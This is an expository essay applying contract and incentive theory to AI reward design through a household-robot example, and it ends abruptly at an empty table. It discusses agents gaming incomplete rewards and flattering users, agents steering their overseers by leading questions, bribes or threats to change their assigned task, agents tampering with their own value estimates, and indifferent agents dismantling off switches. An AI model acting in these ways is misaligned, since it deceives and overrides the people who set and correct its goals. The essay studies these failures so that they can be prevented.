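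The same thing happens in a household where a day with c hours of cooking and t hours of tidying is worth 2√(ct), so that neither task is worth anything without the other. Suppose the housekeeper is comfortable working eight hours. If she gets a fixed wage and is asked to split her time evenly, the day is worth 8. If she also gets a bonus of a penny an hour for cooking, she cooks for all eight hours and the day is worth nothing. The example is extreme because the two tasks are perfect substitutes for her and both are indispensable to the household. In the more general formula, competition between the tasks usually lowers the best bonus rate without reducing it to zero.

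Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why employers often avoid performance pay. Opponents of paying teachers by their students' test scores argued that teachers would stop teaching creative thinking and drill basic skills, and that a fixed salary would be better. In fast food, franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned stores typically had no explicit incentives on sales or profit. Franchisees have a reason to look after the long-term value of the business because they own it, but a large sales bonus would draw the attention of managers, who don't own it, away from that value. The pattern fits the model, although owners and employees differ in other ways that could also explain it.

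An employer can also protect an unmeasured task without changing the pay for the measured one. It can forbid activities that compete for the employee's attention, which Holmstrom and Milgrom treat as a substitute for rewarding the task itself. It can also divide the jobs differently, and they find that an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the rest. The household could hire a cook paid by the meal and a cleaner paid a fixed wage, so the cook's bonus couldn't take time away from cleaning.

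### Noisy measures and misdirected measures

A noisy measure does much less harm than a missing one if the agent doesn't mind risk. Zuo (2024), in *Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments*, studies a risk-neutral agent with several tasks, each with a measure that is noisy but right on average, and assumes that multiplying all efforts by ρ multiplies the agent's cost by ρ^k. The best pay rate for each task is its value to the employer divided by k. With a quadratic cost (k = 2), the rate is half the task's value, however noisy the measure is. Because the rates are proportional to the values, noise alone gives the employer no reason to favour tasks that are easier to measure.

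A measure can also be systematically wrong. In *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, Baker (1992) shows that contracts that base pay on something other than the employer's objective generally fail to produce the best possible outcome, even when the agent is risk-neutral. He also shows that the size of the failure depends on how the measure relates to the objective.

Changing the rate of pay can't repair a misdirected measure. Suppose each unit of effort on cooking or tidying is worth 1 to the household, and effort on each task costs the housekeeper half its square. The best plan is one unit of each, which leaves a surplus of 1. But the household pays by a measure that gives 3 points for a unit of cooking and 1 for a unit of tidying. At a rate of b per point, she does 3b units of cooking and b of tidying, and the surplus is 4b − 5b². The surplus is highest at b = 0.4, where it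 is only 0.8. A higher or lower rate changes how much work she does, but she still cooks three times as much as she tidies.

### What carries over to artificial agents

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons as contracts, because nobody can anticipate, describe and measure everything that matters. As a result, what a designer thinks of as one task is often several. An agent that fetches coffee must also avoid hurting anyone in the break room. An agent that drives must arrive quickly without speeding or crashing, which a designer can reward fairly well, and must also make room for other drivers, which is much harder to reward.

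"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" draws the same lesson as Holmstrom and Milgrom. A designer may have to reward a car's speed less than would otherwise be best, so that an unreliable reward for cooperative driving can still have an effect. Sometimes the designer should leave out a reward for something easy to measure. The paper also notes that people do a lot that their contracts don't mention. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid a vase in its way, whereas a worker paid by the box will walk around it because law, custom and conscience all count against breaking it.

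The rest of the employee model carries over less directly. A trained agent need not tire, prefer one task to another or dislike risk, so its private cost and the cost of noise may both be zero. Something else, such as a limited budget, must then make the tasks compete. The household robot's budget is its eight hours. In *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026), a language model maximises its reward within a budget that represents the computation it may use to produce an answer.

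Weakening the incentive is less useful when the agent has a fixed budget of time. A housekeeper puts in less effort for a smaller bonus because she weighs the bonus against the burden of the work. A robot that is rewarded for cooking but not for tidying will cook for all eight hours, whether it earns 3 points an hour or 0.3. Lowering the weight on cooking helps only if something else competes with it, such as a reward for tidying, even a poor one, or a penalty for departing from earlier behaviour. Removing the cooking reward makes the robot indifferent, like an employee on a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that an indifferent employee does as the employer asks, but a robot will do so only if its earlier training or programming makes it.

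A larger budget doesn't solve the problem either. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan assume that the reward depends on a few coarse features of the output, to model the difficulty of describing exactly what one wants in a prompt. In their model, a bigger budget lets the designer get more output, but only in the same mixtures as before. Suppose the household judges tidiness from a photograph. An hour of real tidying improves the picture by 1, while an hour of stuffing things into cupboards improves it by 2. Any reward that rises with the quality of the photograph will favour stuffing the cupboards, however many hours the robot has.

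They propose a way around this that resembles dividing jobs between two workers. A designer can give copies of the same model different rewards and combine their outputs, which sometimes yields a mixture that no single copy would produce under any reward. They give the example of language models that compile lists of references, where the designer wants a particular balance of topics but can prompt only with broader topics. Combining copies doesn't help with the photograph, because every copy would still choose the cupboards.

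### How far an omitted task can fall

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* how much damage an incomplete reward can do. In their model, people value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but resources are too limited to increase all of them at once. A robot's reward rises with some of these attributes and doesn't depend on the rest, and the robot keeps changing the world to increase its reward.

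They first prove that if the robot's changes settle to a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could score higher by lowering it a little and using the freed resources for an attribute in the reward, so the state would not be final.

The minimum may be tolerable. The robot can't tidy for less than zero hours, so the second household, which wants three hours of cooking and five of tidying, loses only 5 points of value when the robot cooks all day. It would lose much more if the robot could cook faster by chopping up the furniture for firewood. The damage depends on how much worse the robot can make the things its reward leaves out.

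Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give the conditions under which an incomplete reward is certain to push value below any level one cares to name:

- For every level of value, the possible states worth at least that much form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, any change that goes far enough in one direction is either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The first condition is also necessary for the guarantee to hold for every incomplete reward. It is met if value and resource use are both sums over the attributes, the resources needed per unit increase in an attribute never approach zero, and the value gained per unit of resources never rises as an attribute increases and eventually falls towards zero. It fails if value and resource use are both the plain sum of two attributes, because the robot can then raise one attribute and lower the other by the same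 amount forever without changing either total.

Their example is a system that recommends content and affects four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. The system's value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose the system starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 each of diversity and well-being, a total of 16. If its reward is the sum of revenue and engagement quality, and nothing can fall below zero, it ends with about 7.1 each of those two and no diversity or well-being, a total of 14.1. It can pass through the best outcome on the way, so someone who watched only the early stages would think that the reward worked.

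They propose two remedies. One is to have the robot leave the omitted attributes exactly as they were. If its reward also values the other attributes correctly, any gain in reward is a real gain. This is difficult in practice because the designer would have to protect attributes that nobody has listed. The other is to keep changing the reward. At each stage, the designer rewards the attributes that currently yield the most value per unit of resources, and replaces the reward before the robot has gone too far. The second household could reward cooking for the first three hours and then tidying, which would give it the best day, worth 14.

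Changing the reward works only if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up, and doesn't prevent them from changing its reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot might destroy an omitted attribute for a negligible gain in reward, the safest choice is to switch it off immediately. The designer can reach the best possible state by combining both remedies and repeatedly trading the most valuable attribute against the least valuable. This requires knowing the value of every attribute at each stage, including those missing from the current reward.

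### Can a designer predict the distortion?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the employee model to AI systems in general and claim that distortion is inevitable. They assume that the quality of an agent's work has several dimensions, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the agent responds to the evaluation, and that its total effort is limited. They make a further assumption about agents that use tools.

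Let wᵢ be the true value of dimension i and rᵢ its weight in the evaluation. The agent acts as if its weights were

- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a dimension that the evaluation covers
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for one that it doesn't.

The gap parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the agent is driven by the evaluation rather than by values it has already absorbed from its designer. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. The agent divides its effort to maximise the weighted sum of the qualities it produces, with diminishing returns in each.

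The distortion index Dᵢ is the agent's effective weight on a dimension divided by its true weight. The index is 1 − λ for every dimension the evaluation leaves out and higher for the rest. The main proof shows that the omitted dimensions get too little effort. Suppose one of them got more effort than it should. Its index is the lowest, so every other dimension would also have to get more than it should, or the agent could gain by moving effort there. But total effort is fixed, so they can't all get more.

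This part of the argument is sound, but the claim of inevitability needs two qualifications. First, the agent's division of effort must be able to change. Suppose that h hours of a task produce log(1 + h) units of output, and that a unit of cooking is truly worth ten times as much as a unit of tidying. The best way to spend an eight-hour day is then to cook throughout. A robot evaluated only on cooking does the same, so no value is lost. Wang and Huang's formal statement allows this kind of production, but two of its three conclusions are false in this example: that the agent's division of effort differs from the best one, and that value is lost.

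The other qualification is that the evaluation has to ignore some dimensions completely. An evaluation can have fewer outputs than there are dimensions without ignoring any, because one number can respond to every dimension. The robot's reward does this when it adds points for cooking to points for tidying. Wang and Huang argue that an evaluator that gives a single score to the agent's whole performance covers only one dimension, but such a score can also reflect all of them. If the score equals the true value, the agent has no reason to distort anything. This requires each quality to affect the score by the right amount, which is difficult to achieve.

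### Testing the index

An index above 1 does not always mean that the agent puts too much effort into that dimension, even when all dimensions have the same production function. Wang and Huang claim that it does, but a calculation that is not in their paper gives a counterexample. Suppose the household cares equally about cooking, tidying and watering the plants, so the true weights are (1, 1, 1). The evaluation gives cooking a weight of 10 and tidying 1.2 and ignores the plants, and λ is 0.5. With square-root returns, the robot divides its time in proportion to the squares of the effective weights.

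| Task | Evaluation weight | Effective weight | Index | Best share of effort | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 10 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 33.3% | 95.4% |
| Tidying | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 33.3% | 3.8% |
| Watering plants | none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 33.3% | 0.8% |

Tidying gets about 4% of the effort instead of a third, even though the claim implies that a task with an index of 1.1 should get too much. The evaluation overvalues tidying slightly but overvalues cooking far more, and both draw on the same limited time.

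The correct threshold is the value of an extra hour to the agent, by its effective weights, divided by the value of an extra hour to the household under the best plan. Here the threshold is about 3.25, not 1, and only cooking exceeds it. The threshold can also be below 1. If the evaluation weights are 0.5 for cooking and 0.1 for tidying, the index for cooking is 0.75, but cooking gets about half of the robot's time. It is therefore also wrong to claim that a covered dimension with an index below 1 always gets too little effort.

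Some uses of the index remain valid. When the agent puts some effort into every dimension, the one with the highest index gets too much and the one with the lowest gets too little. If output also grows as the same power of effort in every dimension, the index correctly ranks the dimensions by the ratio of actual effort to the best amount. It doesn't rank them by effort alone unless their true weights are equal, although Wang and Huang say it does. For dimensions between the highest and lowest index, a designer has to calculate the threshold.

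One of their applications is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. If the evaluation overvalues user satisfaction more than anything else, their model predicts that a language model will put too much effort into pleasing users. Their explanation of needlessly long answers is weaker because it treats length as a quality that the evaluation overvalues. Their model requires every quality to have a positive true value, but they assume that the designer prefers short answers.

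Finally, Wang and Huang assume that each tool adds at least one new dimension of quality and that some fixed share of the pairs of tools add another. If every pair does, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools create at least 5,050. An evaluator that checks five dimensions per tool would cover at most 91% of them with 10 tools and 10% with 100. The share covered tends to zero if the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. This follows from the assumptions, though many of the new dimensions could be unimportant.

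Their conclusion that the distortion must grow too doesn't follow. In the example of the three household tasks, with λ = 0.5 and square-root returns, the robot achieves 94% of the best possible value if the evaluation covers only cooking, with a weight of 1. Adding tidying, with a weight of 10, lowers this to 72%. If the evaluation covered nothing, the robot's effective weights would all be 0.5 and it would divide its time perfectly, like Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder on a fixed wage. This last result assumes that the robot already values all three tasks correctly, which it must have learned from something other than the evaluation.

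## Agents that can influence which task they are given

So far the robot has decided how to divide its day. Suppose the household now gives it one task a day, using a switch with two settings, "tidy" and "cook", and the robot earns points only for the task the switch shows. A full day of tidying still earns 8 points, and a full day of cooking earns 24. The robot can no longer gain by neglecting its task for the other one, but it can gain by getting a different task. On a day when the household would have chosen "tidy", the robot earns 16 more points if the switch ends up at "cook".

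The robot could press the switch itself or influence the people who press it. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes how an agent that learns its values by asking questions could steer the answers. It could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, or ask leading questions, and in extreme cases it could bribe or threaten them. The household robot might similarly time its request for instructions, for example by asking just before lunch.

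### When the incentive exists

Let p be the probability that the switch ends up at "cook". The robot's expected return is 24p + 8(1 − p) = 8 + 16p, so raising p by a tenth is worth 1.6 points. The incentive depends on three conditions:

- The best returns the robot can attain on the two tasks differ.
- The robot can affect which task it gets.
- Its reward follows the assignment that results, however that came about.

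If any of these fails, the robot has nothing to gain. For example, if its points depended on a note that the household wrote the night before, it would earn nothing for cooking after moving the switch. When all three hold, the incentive can be strong. Three hours of cooking earn 9 points, more than a whole day of tidying, so the robot could spend five hours getting the switch moved and still earn more than if it had tidied all day.

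*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) defines this kind of influence by comparison with an agent that does nothing. An agent has an incentive to influence the reward towards a particular function if that function is the most likely one at the end under any optimal policy, but would not be if the agent did nothing. This working definition is rough and misses some cases. If the household would choose cooking on 60% of days anyway, a robot that raises the figure to 100% doesn't meet the definition, even though it overrides the household on the other 40% of days.

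An agent can also affect a later task by how it does an earlier one. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a robot that gives wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later serves drinks at the bar. Half the guests are adults, and a guest's looks indicate the right age group two times in three. At the door, the robot loses a point if it asks for identification. A human checks for mistakes 1% of the time, and the robot also loses a point if the check finds one. At the bar, it gains a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses a point for each drink it serves to anyone else.

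If the robot were rewarded only for its job at the door, it would give wristbands to guests who look old enough. If it did the same when rewarded for both jobs, it would earn about 0.50 points per guest. It earns 0.99 by giving everybody a wristband, because nearly every guest then becomes a paying customer. Each job's reward works well by itself, and the problem appears only when the designers add the two rewards together.

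### An action that is worse on every score

An agent that can influence its task may choose an action that is worse under every reward function it might end up with. Suppose the household fixes the robot's timetable at four hours of cooking and four of tidying, so the switch decides only which task's score counts. The household will set it to "tidy" unless the robot interferes, and interfering takes half an hour from each task.

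| The robot's action | Cooking score | Tidying score | Switch | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 12 | 4 | Tidy | 4 |
| Move the switch | 10.5 | 3.5 | Cook | 10.5 |

Moving the switch lowers both scores, but the robot does it because its reward is then 10.5 instead of 4. A robot with a fixed reward would never make this choice, whether the reward was for cooking, for tidying or for any positively weighted sum of the two.

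*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example. A child asks one parent for career advice and adopts whatever goal that parent names. The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The banker's reward function gives 10 points and the doctor's gives 1, and both subtract 1 point if the child asks the mother. The child asks her and scores 9, since asking the father would mean adopting the doctor's function and scoring only 1. Yet asking the father scores higher under each function, with 10 instead of 9 under the banker's and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor's.

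### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

The child's choice of parent determines its goal, so it isn't really learning anything. Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that separate learning from this kind of choice. They treat a learning process as a rule that assigns a probability to each candidate reward function R, given a complete history h of everything the agent did and observed.

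The process is uninfluenceable if those probabilities depend only on facts about the environment, which the agent's actions can reveal but not change. In symbols, there must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) for each possible environment μ such that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ)·P(μ | h), summed over the environments.

The other property is unriggability. The process is unriggable if, at every point in the episode, the agent's later actions cannot change the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by the probability that the agent will end up with each. Otherwise, it is riggable.

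The child's process can be any of these kinds, depending on what the parents would say. If they are certain to agree, asking either one reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", it is riggable. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. The child can still influence this process, because the parents may disagree. The goal then depends on whom the child asks, so no fact about the environment settles it.

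Even an unriggable process can reward the robot for choosing its own task without learning which one the household wants. Suppose the household will set the switch in an hour and is equally likely to choose either task. If the robot waits, it works for seven hours and expects (7 + 21)/2 = 14 points. If it tosses a coin and sets the switch itself, it works for eight hours and expects 16. Each task still has a probability of one half, so the robot hasn't rigged the process. But it does the task the household wanted only half the time, and its expected score is 8 if we count only the points for that task.

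In a more extreme example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent is normally rewarded for winning. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded for losing. Either way, the chance that its goal is a win for White is one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent still reverses the reward, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

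Armstrong and colleagues prove three main results:

- Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. In the other direction, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that leads to the same best behaviour, provided the set of possible environments is large enough.
- An agent that acts optimally under an unriggable process never chooses an action that is certain to be worse under every candidate reward function.
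- For every riggable process, there is some way of replacing the candidate reward functions, while keeping the structure of the process, that makes the agent choose such an action.

An uninfluenceable learning process doesn't guarantee that an agent learns the right goal. The chess process is unriggable, so by the first result it too has an uninfluenceable counterpart, and an agent with that counterpart also loses on purpose. An uninfluenceable counterpart can also contain strange rewards. For the child with two independent parents, one version gives one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's when both parents would say "banker".

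The word "certain" matters in the second result. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely to be correct, and the agent can find out which one is and then pursue it. This scores 1 on the correct function and −2 on the other. The agent's expected score on each function is then −0.5, compared with 0 for doing nothing. But the agent always scores 1 on the function that turns out to be correct, so it is right to find out.

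### Two agents and two parents

Armstrong and colleagues tested the child's problem on a small grid. The agent starts with its father one square to the west and its mother two squares to the east. Money to the north is worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope to the south is worth 1 to a doctor. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. If the agent asks nobody, it gives each career a probability of one half.

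The agents learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from trial and error, and each set-up was run 1,000 times. The standard agent adopted the answer of the first parent it asked. The counterfactual agent treated the correct career as the one the mother would have named if the agent had gone straight to her. The table gives the expected reward of the learned policies.

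| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Reward by its own count | Reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer, independently | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
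| Either answer, but always the same | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent walks to its mother for an answer it can already predict, because the money counts for the full 10 only after she says "banker". Going straight to the money would be better under both reward functions. In the second case, it can predict that either parent would say "doctor", so it avoids asking and keeps half of the banker's reward.

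These results show that a simple learner can find the policies the theory predicts, but not how often larger systems have such incentives, since the researchers wrote the learning rule themselves. The low score in the third case also depends on their decision to treat the mother's answer as correct. If the father's answer had been equally good, the standard agent would have done slightly better than the counterfactual one.

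The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with an agent that must follow a reward function in an envelope. If somebody will write the function in an hour, the agent can write its own instead. The agent gains nothing by doing this if it must follow the function that somebody would have written if the agent had never been turned on. Similarly, the household robot could earn points for doing the task the household would have chosen if the robot had stood still all morning.

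The disadvantage is that the real switch no longer controls the robot. If the household changes its mind because of something the robot did, such as burning the lunch, the robot should still follow the choice it would have made otherwise. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and say that a process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable.

### Paying the robot for the change

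Another remedy keeps the real switch and removes the gain from moving it. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, first proposed it for making an AI system indifferent to its own destruction, and later work adapted it to changes of task. Whenever the task changes, the designer does the following:

1. Estimate what the robot would have earned from now on if it had kept the old task.
2. Estimate what it will earn from now on with the new task.
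3. Pay it the first amount minus the second, which may be negative.

| Switch at the start of the day | Points from the task | Payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at "cook" | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Moves from "cook" to "tidy" | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Stays at "tidy" | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Moves from "tidy" to "cook" | 24 | −16 | 8 |

The robot gets the same total whether or not the switch moves, so it has no reason to move it or to stop anyone else from moving it. This also holds if the switch moves partway through the day. After three hours of cooking, the robot has 9 points, and the remaining five hours would bring 15 more from cooking or 5 from tidying. If the task then changes to tidying, the robot receives an adjustment of 10 points, and its total is again 24. If the day begins with no task, the old task is worth nothing, so the adjustment is −8 points for a change to tidying or −24 for a change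 to cooking.

The payment doesn't reduce the robot's effort on its new task, because the designer sets the amount when the task changes and each further hour of tidying still earns a point. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that such an agent acts optimally for the old reward before the change and for the new one afterwards. In their concert example, the payment cancels whatever the robot could gain at the bar from extra wristbands, so the robot gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough.

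### What compensation depends on

Compensation works only if the estimates are accurate or are wrong by the same amount in the same direction. The robot's gain from a change is the overestimate of the old task's value minus the overestimate of the new one's. Suppose the designer correctly values a day of cooking at 24 points but thinks a day of tidying will earn 6 when it really earns 8. The designer then compensates the robot with 18 points for a switch from cooking to tidying. The robot ends up with 26 points, so it gains 2 by getting the household to make the change. If the designer overestimates tidying by 2 points, the robot loses 2 from the change and has a reason to resist it.

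Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the calculation to use the agent's own model of the world, even where that model is wrong. If the robot also believes that tidying will earn 6, it expects the compensating reward to leave it no better or worse off. But this requirement gives the robot a reason to tamper with its estimates. If it could raise its estimate for a day of cooking to 34 just before a move to "tidy", it would receive 10 extra points. *example of double indifference* examines a similar case, where an agent can replace the part of itself that calculates expected values before somebody changes its utility function.

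The compensating rewards may not last either. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that an agent would lose nothing by deleting the part of its reward that provides them. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new task, which should make the arrangement more stable but brings back a little of the original incentive. If the designer subtracts only 99% of the new task's value, switching to "cook" gains the robot 0.24 points and switching to "tidy" gains it 0.08.

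Even with perfect estimates, a robot that is indifferent to whether the switch moves is also indifferent to whether it works. It would take the switch's battery to use in a kitchen timer if that earned it a tenth of a point. Armstrong makes the same point about an off button, which an indifferent AI system might dismantle for raw materials, and says that designers must combine indifference with more active measures. He also mentions the objection that such an agent could build helpers that lack the mechanism for changing goals. *Indifference* extends the method to several agents, each indifferent to changes in the others' rewards as well as its own, though this would help only with agents the designer knows about.

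An indifferent robot also plans badly for a change it can predict. In Armstrong's version, the signal to change goals passes through a random process that has a tiny chance of blocking it, and the agent plans as if the signal will be blocked. A robot due to switch from cooking to tidying at noon would use up all the cleaning cloths in the morning if that earned it a hundredth of a point from cooking. It would also bet at any odds that the switch will stay at "cook".

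This may be hard to avoid. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that no agent can robustly and coherently combine two conditions that seem desirable. One is a weak form of indifference to an event, and the other restricts the agent's preferences between actions that make the event equally likely.

### Giving every task the same maximum

A simpler remedy is to rescale the rewards so that every task has the same maximum. If the household lowers the reward for cooking from 3 points an hour to 1, a full day of either task earns 8 points. The robot then has no reason to care which way the switch is set, and nobody has to calculate how many points to give it when the switch moves. Unlike an indifferent robot, it may also have some reason to keep the switch working if it earns nothing while no task is set.

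Rescaling is safe only if the robot does one assigned task at a time. If it could choose how to divide its day between tasks, an hour of cooking would earn it no more reward than an hour of tidying under the new weights, even though the catering household values cooking more. The designer would also have to rescale any penalties to match.

The incentive to influence the task returns whenever one task is unusually hard. Suppose the stove works for only half of today, so that a day of cooking earns 4 points while tidying still earns 8. The robot now gains 4 points by getting the switch set to "tidy". With the original weights and compensation, cooking would be worth 12 points today and tidying 8, so compensation of 4 points for a move to "tidy" would leave the robot no better off. But the designer would have to know about the stove to set that amount. Compensation based on a normal day would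 be 16 points, and the robot would gain 12 points from the change.

Equal averages don't solve the problem. In a thought experiment that Armstrong calls "Cake or Death", an agent thinks it equally likely that it should bake cakes or kill people. In one version, it can produce three of one but only one of the other, and it learns which is easier before it acts. Both goals have an average maximum of 2, so rescaling by averages changes nothing. If the agent doesn't ask which goal is right, it pursues the easier one and expects a value of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. It therefore avoids asking when it expects to hear that the harder goal is right, which would bring only 1, and asks when it expects to hear that the easier goal is right, which would bring 3.

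The agent in this example changes the probability of each goal given which one is easy, though the overall probability of each stays at one half. Armstrong therefore proposes a stricter condition, under which no action may change the expected probability of a goal, given any fact. An agent that met this condition would treat the hard option as the right one before it asked, so it would gain nothing by staying ignorant. Armstrong doesn't know how to build such an agent, and suspects the condition may be too strong to be useful.

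*The non indifferent behaviour of stratified indifference* describes a similar weakness in a variant of the indifference method. People choose each of two utility functions half the time, and each function is worth 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The AI system can't change these probabilities, but it can affect whether people choose a function when it is worth 1 or when it is worth 0. If it does nothing, they always choose the function worth 0. It can take an action that ensures they always choose the one worth 1.

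A household robot might always have a working stove when its switch is set to "cook", and this could be good or bad. If the robot repairs the stove whenever the switch is set to "cook", it makes its assigned task easier, as the household would want. If it gets the switch set to "cook" only when the stove is already working, it chooses its own task. The robot could earn the same points either way, so a designer who wants to rule out only the second behavior has to look at how the robot earned them.

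## When a rare penalty makes avoidance pay

Suppose the household lets the robot plan its own day again, but takes away L points whenever it starts a fire. The chance of a fire is 0.001 in each hour of cooking, as before. Tidying now risks a fire too, because the robot sometimes leaves papers near a heater. The chance of a fire is 0.0002 in each hour of tidying. An idle robot starts no fires and earns nothing. A fire doesn't end the robot's day.

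### Cooking, tidying or doing nothing

With a chance of 0.001 an hour, the penalty costs the robot 0.001L points on average for each hour of cooking. Its expected reward per hour is therefore

- 3 − 0.001L for cooking
- 1 − 0.0002L for tidying
- 0 for idling.

Returns are linear, so the robot spends the whole day on whichever activity has the highest rate. Cooking beats tidying if 3 − 0.001L > 1 − 0.0002L, which simplifies to L < 2,500. Tidying beats idling if 0.0002L < 1, or L < 5,000. Cooking would still beat idling at any penalty below 3,000, but above 2,500 tidying has a higher rate than cooking.

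| Penalty L | Cooking | Tidying | Idling | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0 | Cooks |
| 2,500 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Cooks or tidies |
| 4,000 | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | Tidies |
| 5,000 | −2.0 | 0 | 0 | Tidies or idles |
| 6,000 | −3.0 | −0.2 | 0 | Idles |

The rarity of fires makes no difference in this model, because a robot that cares only about its average reward and knows the true chances treats a 0.001 chance per hour of losing 6,000 points the same as a certain loss of 6 points an hour. But rarity makes the robot's behaviour harder for an observer to understand. Even if the robot cooked all day, it would start a fire on only about one day in 125, so someone could watch it idle for months and never see the event it was avoiding.

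With diminishing returns, the robot gradually cooks less as the penalty L grows. Suppose that c hours of cooking earn 3√c points and the only alternative is to idle. The robot stops cooking when another minute would add as much to its expected penalty as to its points, which happens when 3/(2√c) = 0.001L, or c = (1,500/L)². It cooks for four hours if the penalty is 750, for one hour if it is 1,500 and for a quarter of an hour if it is 3,000.

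### A careful way to cook

So far the robot could reduce its risk only by cooking less. Now suppose it can also cook carefully, staying by the stove and using lower heat. This is slower, so the robot earns 2 points an hour instead of 3, but the chance of a fire falls to 0.0001. The expected reward is 2 − 0.0001L an hour.

Fast cooking beats careful cooking when the extra point outweighs the extra expected penalty of 0.0009L, which is true when L is below about 1,111. Careful cooking always beats tidying, because it earns more points and is less likely to start a fire. It also beats idling until L reaches 20,000. The robot therefore cooks fast when L is below about 1,111, cooks carefully when L is between 1,111 and 20,000, and idles when L is higher. With a penalty of 6,000, the robot idled before, but now it cooks carefully for an expected 1.4 points an hour.

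What matters here is controllability, or how far the agent can lower the chance of the penalised event while still doing the task. Let the fast method pay v points an hour with a chance p of a fire, and let the careful method pay u with a chance q. The robot prefers the careful method to the fast one when L exceeds (v − u)/(p − q), and prefers idling to the careful method when L exceeds u/q. There is a range of penalties between these two values only if

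q/p < u/v.

For the robot ever to choose careful cooking, care must reduce the risk by a larger proportion than it reduces the reward. Careful cooking keeps two thirds of the reward and a tenth of the risk, so it easily meets this condition. If care lowered the chance of a fire only to 0.0008, it would keep four fifths of the risk, and the robot would never choose it. A penalty of 3,000 would then make the robot give up cooking and tidy instead, whereas with the more effective precautions the same penalty makes the robot cook carefully.

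The size of the penalty still matters, because a large enough penalty will make the robot stop cooking if careful cooking leaves any risk. The robot would keep cooking at any penalty only if care removed the risk completely.

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained language-model agents with penalties for actions that the agents could avoid while still doing their tasks. In one experiment, a small model worked on computer problems by typing commands, and it was penalised for destructive commands, such as deleting files wholesale. Over five training runs, the penalised agents averaged 0.66 violations per episode, compared with 3.71 for agents rewarded only for solving the problem. The penalised agents also stayed active, issuing about 13 productive commands per episode, compared with about 4 for the others.

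The model solved only about a tenth of these problems with or without the penalty, so this experiment can't show whether avoiding destructive commands makes an agent less successful. On simpler simulated tasks in customer service and system administration, the agents kept a high success rate and almost stopped breaking the rules. But their training also included credit for compliant actions and a few demonstrations of compliant behaviour, and without these the results varied from run to run.

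When Li and Shi removed the reward for success and kept only the penalty, the agents' success rate fell to zero in every run. They call this the "inaction trap". The robot would behave the same way if cooking and tidying earned no points, because u/q would be zero and any penalty would make idling the best plan.

### When avoidance is excessive

Economists who study accident law have asked when people should give up a risky activity and when they should just take more care. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, separates how much care people take from how much of a risky activity they do. Drivers, for example, decide both how carefully and how far to drive. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, lets z be the number of times someone engages in an activity, b(z) the benefit, x the cost of care each time, and p(x) the chance of an accident that does harm h. Society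 wants to maximise

b(z) − z(x + p(x)h).

If the person must pay for the harm h from every accident, their own gain matches society's, so they choose the right amount of both care and activity. This assumes that they don't mind risk and that nobody else can affect the chance of an accident. Likewise, if the robot's penalty L equals the true harm and its points measure everything else correctly, the robot's best plan is also the best plan for the household.

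Avoidance is therefore excessive only if something else is wrong. In a household where a fire would do damage worth 6,000 points, the best plan is careful cooking, which is worth 11.2 points a day. Each row of the table after the first changes one thing, and each change is enough to make the robot idle.

| What is wrong | Careful cooking as the robot values it, per hour | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
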